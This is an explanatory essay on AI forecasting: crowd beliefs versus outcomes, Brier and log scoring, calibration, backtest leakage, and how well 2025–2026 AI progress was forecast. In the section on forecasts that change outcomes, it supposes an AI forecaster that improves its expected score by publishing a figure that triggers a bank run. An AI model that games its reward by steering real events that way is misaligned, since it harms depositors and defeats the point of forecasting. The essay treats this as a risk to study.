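# Should an AI forecaster predict what people expect or what will happen?

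## What people expect, what will happen, and how forecasts are scored

A forecast is a probability that someone gives for an event before knowing whether it will happen. Researchers now ask for forecasts from language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from a vast body of human writing, which contains evidence about how the world works as well as people's opinions about what will happen next, some of which are wrong. So when a model answers a question about the future, it may be reporting what people expect or estimating what will happen.

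Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a certain bill by the end of June. A few hundred people have given their probabilities, and the combined figure is 60%. The public evidence (committee votes, the fate of similar bills, and the number of members who have declared support) points to 75%. By the end of June, the bill will either have passed or not.

The crowd forecast, c, combines many people's probabilities that the bill will pass, and is 0.60. The best probability given the evidence, p, is 0.75. The outcome, y, is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. A model should answer 60% if the user wants to know what people expect, and 75% if the user wants to know what will happen. Even if the bill fails, 75% is still the right answer to the question of what will happen, because nothing available beforehand showed that it would fail.

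Anyone can look up c and y, but nobody ever observes p. The value of p also depends on what the forecaster is allowed to know. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) defines the true probability of an election win as conditional on a given set of information, so a new poll changes it. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2023) point out that some bettors do better than others, perhaps by more than luck. They offer this against the sceptical view that a one-off event either has no true probability or has one that nobody can use to rank a guess of 60% above a guess of 40%. Skill at estimating p can show up over many questions, even though nobody observes p on any of them.

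### Where crowd forecasts come from

Many crowd forecasts are market prices. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, Kalshi or Manifold, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event occurs and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the bill has a 75% chance of passing will buy that contract at 60 cents, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is lower push the price down by selling. The resulting price, read as a percentage, is the crowd forecast.

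Other crowd forecasts come from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same questions and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The crowd forecast is often the median of these probabilities. The best-known tournament began in 2011, when IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started posing 100 to 150 questions a year. Each year the organisers named the top 1% of participants "superforecasters" (*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, 2014).

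Some researchers treat the market price as the best available estimate of p. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) does so explicitly, on the ground that markets are the most accurate source of probabilities available. This is a reasonable default, but it fails for some classes of question. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The average final price was 49.4%, but 45.0% of the events happened, a gap of 4.4 percentage points compared with 0.9 in markets on outside events. The excess optimism came from other people's trading, since it was absent when the markets opened and appeared even when the person the market was about never traded.

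### Two scores and why they reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome y, (f − y)², averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. The log score, in its lower-is-better form, is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier penalty of 1 and a log penalty of infinity.

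Both are proper scoring rules: forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For these two rules any other report does strictly worse, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call strictly proper. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines, and Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, builds his analysis of tournaments on the result. The event happens with probability p and costs the forecaster (1 − f)². It fails to happen with probability 1 − p and costs f². The expected score is therefore

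p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term, p(1 − p), comes from uncertainty in the world. It is the same for everyone, and no forecaster with the same evidence can avoid it. The second term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when f = p.

For the bill, the expected penalty for a forecast of 75% is p(1 − p) = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Repeating the crowd's 60% adds 0.15², or 0.0225, for a total of 0.2100. The log score ranks the two forecasts in the same order, with expected penalties of about 0.562 for 75% and 0.612 for 60%.

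Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. One example is the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. If p is 0.75, an honest forecast of 75% has an expected penalty of 0.375, while a forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.25, so a forecaster trying to minimize the penalty would learn to exaggerate. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a prize for first place has a similar effect even when the underlying score is proper, because near the end of a tournament, a player in third place does better to gamble on extreme forecasts than to give honest ones.

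Propriety also doesn't guarantee that the forecaster is aiming at the right target. If forecasts are scored against the crowd forecast instead of the outcome, using (f − c)², 60% gets a perfect score of zero and 75% loses 0.0225. The earlier example gave that same 0.0225 penalty to the 60% forecast because it scored forecasts against the outcome.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standing test of AI forecasters that makes this switch in practice. Some of its questions come from prediction markets. The benchmark scores forecasts on these questions against the previous day's crowd forecast until the questions resolve, and against the outcomes afterward. Before a question resolves, a model that rightly disagreed with the crowd therefore scores worse than one that copied it.

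### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Nobody can observe an event's probability p from a single question, so checking a forecaster requires pooling many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if about three quarters of the events it gave about a 75% chance happen, and its other probability levels match outcomes in the same way.

Calibration is easy to mistake for accuracy. A standard decomposition of the Brier score, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out for AI forecasters, separates the two. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Then, up to small differences within each group,

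Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. Calibration error (the technical literature calls it "reliability") is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and b, so it measures how well the forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones. Imagine 200 questions, half of them with events that happen 80% of the time and half with events that happen 20% of the time:

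| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% to everything | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| Says 80% or 20%, correctly sorted | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1600 |
| Says 95% or 5%, correctly sorted | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. The overconfident one in the last row is badly calibrated and still far better.

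A crowd can be in the same position. Suppose it gives each of many events a 60% chance, and exactly 60% of them happen. The crowd is then calibrated at that level. But half of those events may have a 75% chance, like the bill, and the other half 45%. A forecaster who can tell them apart beats the crowd by 0.0225 a question, and checking the crowd's calibration would not reveal that this was possible. The main weakness of the self-prediction markets on Manifold was similar, in that their prices failed to separate the people who would succeed from those who would not. So when Chen and colleagues corrected the prices for the optimism of earlier markets, later forecasts improved by only 1.5%.

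### Why a few dozen questions are too few

The score on a single question depends more on luck than on skill. If the bill passes, the 75% forecast scores 0.0625 and the 60% forecast scores 0.16. If it fails, they score 0.5625 and 0.36, so the worse forecast wins one time in four. A forecaster who always says 60% comes out ahead about one time in five over 30 similar, independent questions, and about one time in 25 over 100.

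That is an easy case, with one forecaster exactly right every time and the other 15 points off. Two good forecasters differ by less, or are each wrong on some questions. In simulations of 100-question contests, Aldous found that a forecaster with a typical error of 5 points beat one with a typical error of 10 points only 77% of the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many questions a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage over the market, assuming that forecaster and market typically disagree by 15 points. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score takes about 350 questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400. These figures treat the questions as independent. Real questions are often correlated, such as ten about the same election, and then the test needs more of them.

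In 2010, MacKay won a tournament run by the mathematics department at York on forecasting the 64 matches of the football World Cup. The winning margin was 0.002, and the runner-up had submitted the crowd forecast, using probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. MacKay later estimated that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 before skill is the likely explanation, so the contest could not show whether MacKay's estimates were better than copying the bookmakers' odds.

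Contests with many entrants make this worse. Aldous also simulated a contest of 300 forecasters whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points. The very best never won, and the winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate. The best forecasters give nearly the same answers, so their scores are nearly the same, and one of the many less accurate forecasters beats them because its errors happen to lean toward the actual outcomes. The model is simple, and the effect weakens when even the best entrants make sizeable errors. Still, it is a reason for caution about whichever AI system tops a long leaderboard.

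### How models learn, and how answers leak

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The penalty is usually the log score, and the outcome is whatever a person actually wrote next. Later stages often include reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The grade can be based on a proper scoring rule. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the negative of the Brier score as the reward. Training compares each forecast with a value called its label, which can be the outcome or the crowd forecast.

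A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text is supposed to end. The cutoff matters because researchers seldom want to wait months for answers. Instead, they backtest by asking the model about events that have already resolved, as though from an earlier date. The test is unfair if information from after that date reaches the model, which is called leakage.

Leakage can come through the model itself. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a model reading a 2021 statement from the US Federal Reserve. If the model's training text already described the rise in inflation that followed, the model doesn't need to infer it from the statement's wording. Published cutoffs are a weak protection, according to Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, because developers issue them as guidance for users and some cover only the pretraining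 text. Leakage can also come through search. When the same researchers searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, an association that only makes sense after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Even the choice of questions can give answers away. If a tester in 2025 includes the old question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not have resolved before 2026.

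A small amount of leakage can greatly improve a forecaster's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as moving a forecast from what it would otherwise have been towards the actual outcome. Suppose the forecast for the bill would have been 60% without leakage and the bill passed, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a faint memory of the news moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04. That is three quarters of the possible improvement, from moving the forecast only halfway. In the paper's model, the improvement is also largest when the outcome surprised the crowd. A forecaster with real insight would stand out on the same questions, so a model with leakage can look just like one that predicts better than people do.

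The usual check for memorized answers is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Four of the five still failed, because training data legitimately contains more information relevant to the months just after it ends than to later ones. The cleanest test is still to ask several hundred questions whose answers nobody can yet look up, then wait for the outcomes.

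## Deciding which of the two a forecast is for

Nobody can judge a forecaster fairly before deciding what its forecasts are for. In the example of the bill, some users need the crowd's estimate of 60%, while others need the 75% that the evidence supports.

### When people's beliefs are the target

Suppose a trader can buy the contract on the bill at 60 cents but would have to sell it next week. The trader's profit would be next week's price minus 60 cents, whether or not the bill eventually passes. If a minister is about to give a gloomy speech that won't change any votes but will probably scare other traders and push the price down to 55 cents, the trader would probably lose 5 cents, even though someone who bought now and held the contract until the end of June would gain 15 cents on average.

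In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice of all the entrants. Picking one's own favourites is a poor strategy, and picking the faces that most people really find prettiest isn't much better, because the other entrants are also trying to guess what everyone else will pick.

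Predicting what other traders expect, as in the beauty contest, matters to a trader only when the price is wrong. If the price always equalled p, the best probability given the evidence, today's price would also be the best forecast of next week's price, because it would already reflect anything traders could foresee. Predicting the price and predicting the outcome would then give the same number.

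With opinion polls, what people say is itself the outcome. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked 421 people for several forecasts about the coming year, including the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The research group Epoch AI later scored the answers. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Even a forecaster who thought the public should worry more about technology, or who had seen the other forecasters' median of 2%, needed to give a low number, because the question was about the public's opinion rather than the forecasters'.

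Central banks survey households about future inflation because workers who expect prices to rise by 5% ask for larger pay rises, and firms that expect it raise their own prices. Even if the best forecast is 3%, the bank wants to know that households expect 5%. A model used in place of the survey should reproduce the households' mistake, because correcting it would misreport what they expect.

### When only the outcome matters

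Suppose preparing now for the new law costs a company $70,000 and saves it $100,000 if the bill passes. Preparing pays if the chance of passage is above 70%, the cost divided by the saving. The company would wait if it relied on the crowd's 60%, but at 75% it should prepare, for an expected gain of $5,000. Other people's beliefs about the bill matter to this company only as evidence about whether it will pass.

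An insurer's costs also depend on what happens, not on what people expect. A policy that pays out $1 million costs the insurer $10,000 on average if the chance of a claim is 1%, and $30,000 if it is 3%. An insurer that charges $10,000 because everyone believes the chance is 1% loses an average of $20,000 a policy if it is actually 3%. Customers' beliefs affect what they will pay, so the insurer may also want a forecast of those beliefs, but it needs to keep the two forecasts separate.

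Governments usually want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, which is harder to forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains why an accurate conditional forecast can mislead them. For example, the economy might be more likely to do badly after a Democratic victory only because a bad economy helped the Democrats win. Voters and officials need a causal forecast, which compares two worlds that differ only in the decision.

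There is often no crowd forecast for conditional or causal questions. A prediction market has to refund its traders when the condition isn't met, and it can't pay out on a causal claim that nobody can observe. AI forecasters will answer these questions, but it is unclear how well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested AI forecasters on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

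### Wording the question

"Is the bill expected to pass by the end of June?" leaves out who is doing the expecting. A model could reasonably answer with the market price or with its own estimate. Naming the thing that will settle the question removes the ambiguity:

| Ambiguous wording | Asks about belief | Asks about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bill expected to pass by the end of June? | At what price will the contract on the bill trade at noon on 1 June? | What is the probability that parliament passes the bill by 30 June? |
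| What is the outlook for inflation? | What median rate will households give in December's survey? | By how much will consumer prices rise over the next 12 months? |
| Who is the favourite to win the election? | Who will lead the polling average on 1 October? | Who will win the election? |

Experienced question writers get this wrong too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. One question set out slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, objected that the organisers had reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The organisers agreed to make clear that the figures were about which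 scenario would match best, but the reader also doubted that they were probabilities at all.

That second objection looks right. A panelist who is certain that the slow scenario will come closest, but who expects colleagues to split 60 to 40 in its favor, should answer 60%, because the question is in effect about what colleagues think. Reading that 60% as a probability would suggest a doubt that the panelist doesn't have.

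### The case for deferring to the crowd, and against

For someone who wants to know the outcome, the crowd forecast is usually the best cheap estimate. It costs nothing to look up and it combines the evidence of many people, some with money at stake. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Manifold's prices for outside events were close to right on average. AI systems do no better than the market at forecasting interest rate decisions, and no worse, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

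Disagreeing with a good crowd is also risky. If p is 75% and the crowd is at 60%, any forecast between 60% and 90% has a better expected Brier score than the crowd's. But if p is really 62%, the error in a 75% forecast adds 0.0169 to its expected score, compared with only 0.0004 for the crowd's. The forecaster doesn't know p, so it needs a reason to think the crowd is wrong, such as evidence the traders have missed or a known bias in markets of that type.

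The case against deferring to the market is that a forecaster that repeats the market price, though as accurate as the market, gives nothing new to a user who already knows the price. It also can't expect to make money, because a trader can expect a profit only by disagreeing with the price and being right to. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports meeting a startup founder who said that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Luck may have played a part, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

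Widespread copying would also make the crowd's forecasts worse. A market price combines traders' evidence only if they contribute some of their own. If many traders used models that copied the price, it would increasingly reflect earlier prices instead of new evidence.

The choice depends largely on whether a crowd forecast exists. Prediction markets cover only a small selection of general-interest questions, so on most other questions even a model's guess at what a crowd would predict can be useful. Where a crowd forecast exists, a model can report it with its own estimate and explain any difference. The user can then decide how much weight to give each, and a tester can check whether the model's estimate adds information to the crowd's.

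### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far the outcome has not depended on the forecast, but in a bank run it can. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so it can't repay all its depositors at once. If enough of them believe it will fail, they withdraw their money, and a bank that would have survived fails. Each depositor has to guess what the others will do, as in Keynes's competition, but here the guesses also determine whether the bank survives.

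Suppose a widely trusted AI forecaster publishes a probability that the bank will fail. If the figure is below 10%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If it is 10% or higher, they panic and the chance is 99%. Publishing either 2% or 99% would therefore make that forecast accurate, so evidence about the bank's finances cannot settle which one to publish.

A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Even an accurate forecast has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. Nobody could change that penalty for the bill, but here the forecaster can change it through the forecast it publishes. The expected penalty is 0.0196 after publishing 2% and 0.0099 after publishing 99%, so a forecaster trying only to get the best score would start the run. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says the only sure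 way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. The risk arises when a developer trains a model on live questions and people act on its published answers. Training on questions that have already resolved doesn't reward influencing events, since a forecast can't change their outcomes.

A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a health agency announces an 80% chance of a measles outbreak, enough people may get vaccinated to stop it. The forecast then gets a poor score even though it did what the agency hoped. One remedy is to ask for the probability assuming nobody acts on the forecast, but if people do act, the forecast can't be scored. Another is to keep the forecast private until the question resolves, which works for testing a model but is little use to people who need a warning.

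### Forecasts of AI progress

In a recent case, what forecasters expected of AI differed greatly from what happened. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

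On September 8 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents showed that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

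On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a group of independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm a day later that every step was valid. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Within three months, AI had solved or helped to solve two of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems.

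A forecast of 5% for something that then happens has a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible. One such miss proves little, since one in 20 of the events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance will happen. But other forecasts had also suggested that such an event was unlikely soon. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. In June 2026 the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was December 2035.

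These questions were worded differently, and their wording explains some of the low forecasts. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters, requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. LEAP asked whether AI would solve a problem or substantially help to, but counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute said so, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave only 2% for 2027 because of that rule. A "no" in 2027 would fit his forecast, even though AI solved the problems in 2026. The wording doesn't explain the 5% as easily. Alexander doesn't quote the question exactly, but if it had required a two-year wait, the right answer for "this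 year" would have been about zero.

For 2030 Mayland gave 40%, while the median was about 20% among both the panel's experts and its superforecasters. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast most. In early 2025 he said the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Later press coverage suggested the problem was Navier–Stokes, which a rival company solved about 20 months after the remark. Mayland had expected the other panelists to give the remark more weight.

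The record looks better outside mathematical research. These are the main results from Epoch AI's scoring of the AI Digest survey:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths questions with known answers) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
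| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two others and too high on one. They also overestimated public concern and underestimated revenue by almost half. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three related questions are far too few to judge anyone by. The respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected machines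 to outdo people at every task by 2030, so scepticism about AI doesn't explain why their revenue forecast was too low.

Todd compared several groups' AI forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

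*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put actual progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at 75%. Forecasts based on benchmarks can also overstate what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that benchmark trends suggest models can manage with data from inside two AI companies. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

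One forecaster's errors can differ a good deal by subject. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the testing organisation METR, made predictions for the rest of the year. Cotra's median guess was that by December the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from five, although the measurement was very uncertain (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours). In August, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics but roughly on track in making videos and organising events.

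### Did AI forecasters make the same errors?

On at least one question they did. Alexander attributes the 5% to top human and AI forecasters, and adds that both have underestimated AI progress every year. But his summary is second-hand and doesn't list AI forecasts that could be compared with the human forecasts Epoch AI and Todd scored, so we don't know how large the AI forecasters' errors were on other questions.

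A shared error doesn't show that the models copied it from people, either. A model could have picked up the 5% from human commentary. It could also have reasoned from history, as Mayland partly did in noting that the seven problems were about a century old on average and that mathematicians had solved one. General weakness at forecasting is unlikely to explain the error. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that professional forecasters' lead over the best AI systems on a broad set of questions in summer 2026 was too small to be significant.

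Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a special problem with forecasting AI, and there is a fair amount to support them. If AI as a whole moves faster than expected, nearly every forecast about it will be too low, so many misses may reflect a single surprise. The benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey were mostly good. Surveys of experts have also done well before. Alexander opens *Through a Glass Darkly* by crediting the 352 AI researchers Katja Grace surveyed in 2016 with foreseeing an AI revolution that everyone else missed.

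A single surprise doesn't easily explain errors in the same direction year after year. Todd's own mistakes suggest a more ordinary cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd, unsure whether that would last, often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when on the curve that scores were following it was as big as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, and the forecasts then improved.

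That looks like a bias forecasters can fix, at least where there is a trend to extend. There was no such trend for unsolved mathematical problems, and Todd was as wrong about them as almost everyone else, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and when he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

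## Why a model trained on human text repeats human beliefs, and when it does better

In pretraining, a language model sees the start of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Suppose many passages raise the same question, and 70% of their writers answer with a popular myth while 30% answer correctly. Nothing earlier in the passages shows which kind of writer is at work. If the model gives the myth a probability of q, its average penalty under the log score is

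−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The average penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, the share of writers who repeat the myth, because it depends on what writers say, regardless of whether the myth is true. A model that gives the myth 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while a model that gives it 1% because the myth is false has an average penalty of 3.23.

Developers still have to turn the probabilities into an answer. If the model draws its answers at random in proportion to the probabilities, 70% of them will be the myth. Most systems can also adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, τ, which raises every probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the myth's share rises to 84%, and close to 0 the model gives the most likely answer every time, so every user gets the mistake that seven in ten writers make. Researchers call such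 an answer an imitative falsehood, and TruthfulQA tests for them with questions that many people get wrong.

Forecasts can go wrong in the same way. A model that had learned to continue pre-2026 commentary on the Millennium Prize Problems would probably have given AI a low chance of solving one, without weighing any evidence about mathematics or AI.

### Text that records what happened

A good deal of text isn't opinion, though. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. His example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer could start from the primes and multiply, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, researchers write the results section of a paper by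 running the experiment and recording what they saw, while a model has to work out the results from the description of the method. News stories also report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

A preview of the bill published in May might read "most observers expect the bill to". The model does best there by predicting what observers usually say, which moves it towards the crowd's 60%. A report published in July might read "parliament has", followed by "passed" or "rejected". Over many bills with similar evidence behind them, three quarters of those reports will continue with "passed", so a model that gives "passed" 75% has a lower average penalty on the next word than one that repeats the crowd's 60%. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for forecasting better than the commentators, but only on the words that depend on the outcome.

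It is harder to say how strong that reward is in practice. Only a word or two in a long article may depend on the result, and a model with limited capacity can often reduce its penalty more easily by learning style and grammar. The model can also memorise the result of a famous event instead of learning to predict it, because thousands of other articles report it. An obscure laboratory finding that appears in only one paper is harder to memorise, so it probably teaches the model more about forecasting.

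Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about how much it proves. One objected that its title is about what the models are, while its argument is only about the task they train on. Another defended a narrower claim that seems right: the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. That rules out one argument for a ceiling, but it doesn't establish how far a real model will get. Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, also separates the task from the system that performs it. In Alexander's account, people also predict what their senses will deliver next, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason.

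A model's answer to a question can also differ from what it could predict. Yudkowsky compares a model to an actress who can guess which mistakes a person will make and then performs them on stage. She need not be as mistake-prone as the person she plays, but the audience still hears the mistakes. The question "What is the chance that the bill passes?" looks like the start of a forum thread or newspaper column, where someone's opinion usually follows. A pretrained model could therefore give "passed" a 75% probability when predicting the text of a news report, yet answer the direct question with 60%. Later training, in which people rate the answers, can move the model towards answering as an expert would or towards repeating what the raters already believe.

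### Beating every writer by taking a vote

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define transcendence as a model scoring higher than every expert who produced its training data, and they prove when this can happen.

A model transcends its training experts when it scores higher than the best of them. The theorem on when this happens assumes unlimited data and experts who all answer the same questions equally often. The model with the lowest loss then gives each answer the average of the probabilities the experts give it. If it samples answers at temperature 1, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't score higher than the best expert. Near temperature zero, it always gives the answer with the highest average probability, which amounts to a vote among the experts. Low temperatures therefore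 produce transcendence exactly when this vote scores higher than the best expert.

The paper describes a few cases in which the vote does so. One is a single expert who usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks one at random. The errors are spread over many answers, so the right answer is still the most common. Another is a group of experts who are each right about their own subject and guess at random about the rest.

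To test this, the researchers trained small models on records of games from the chess site Lichess. The records contained only the moves and results, not the rules or the board. Each model's training data used games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, and each model then played 300 games against a chess program at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, presumably ones where weak players often blunder but rarely in the same way.

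The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less among those players. They suggest that players rated 1000 play roughly like 1500 players who make random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 may all lack some understanding that 2000 players have, in which case a vote among them would not supply it. The researchers say their result shows a way to remove errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

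### Scattered errors and shared errors

The result of a vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose 40% of writers give the right answer to a question and the other 60% spread evenly over six wrong ones, at 10% each. Most writers are wrong, but the right answer is still the most common. Compare the myth, where 30% are right and the other 70% all make the same mistake:

| Temperature | Right answers when errors scatter | Right answers when 70% share one error |
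|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The same setting that removes scattered errors makes a shared one universal.

Even when a model averages out the scattered errors of individual forecasters, it may only match the crowd forecast, which has already averaged out most of them. Suppose individual forecasts for the bill range from 40% to 80% and cluster around 60%. A model that gives the most common figure will answer 60%, the same as the median. Over many questions that method beats most individuals, who make scattered errors as well as shared ones, but it doesn't beat the crowd. The 15-point gap between 60% and 75% is a shared error, so choosing the most common figure doesn't remove it. The chess result therefore supports only the claim that a model can outperform every individual in its training data, which is easier than outperforming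 the crowd.

Training might also make a model favour correct statements more than their frequency in the text alone would. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When every wrong solution of a given type followed the same false rule, models of every size gave the correct solution about half of the probability.

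The usual measure would have made this effect look much larger. Researchers commonly compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, and on that test the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer the higher probability 87% of the time. Much of that figure arises because random errors split the wrong half of the probability among many answers, so each gets only a small share. Krestnikov avoided this problem by adding up the probabilities of every wrong answer the error generator could have produced.

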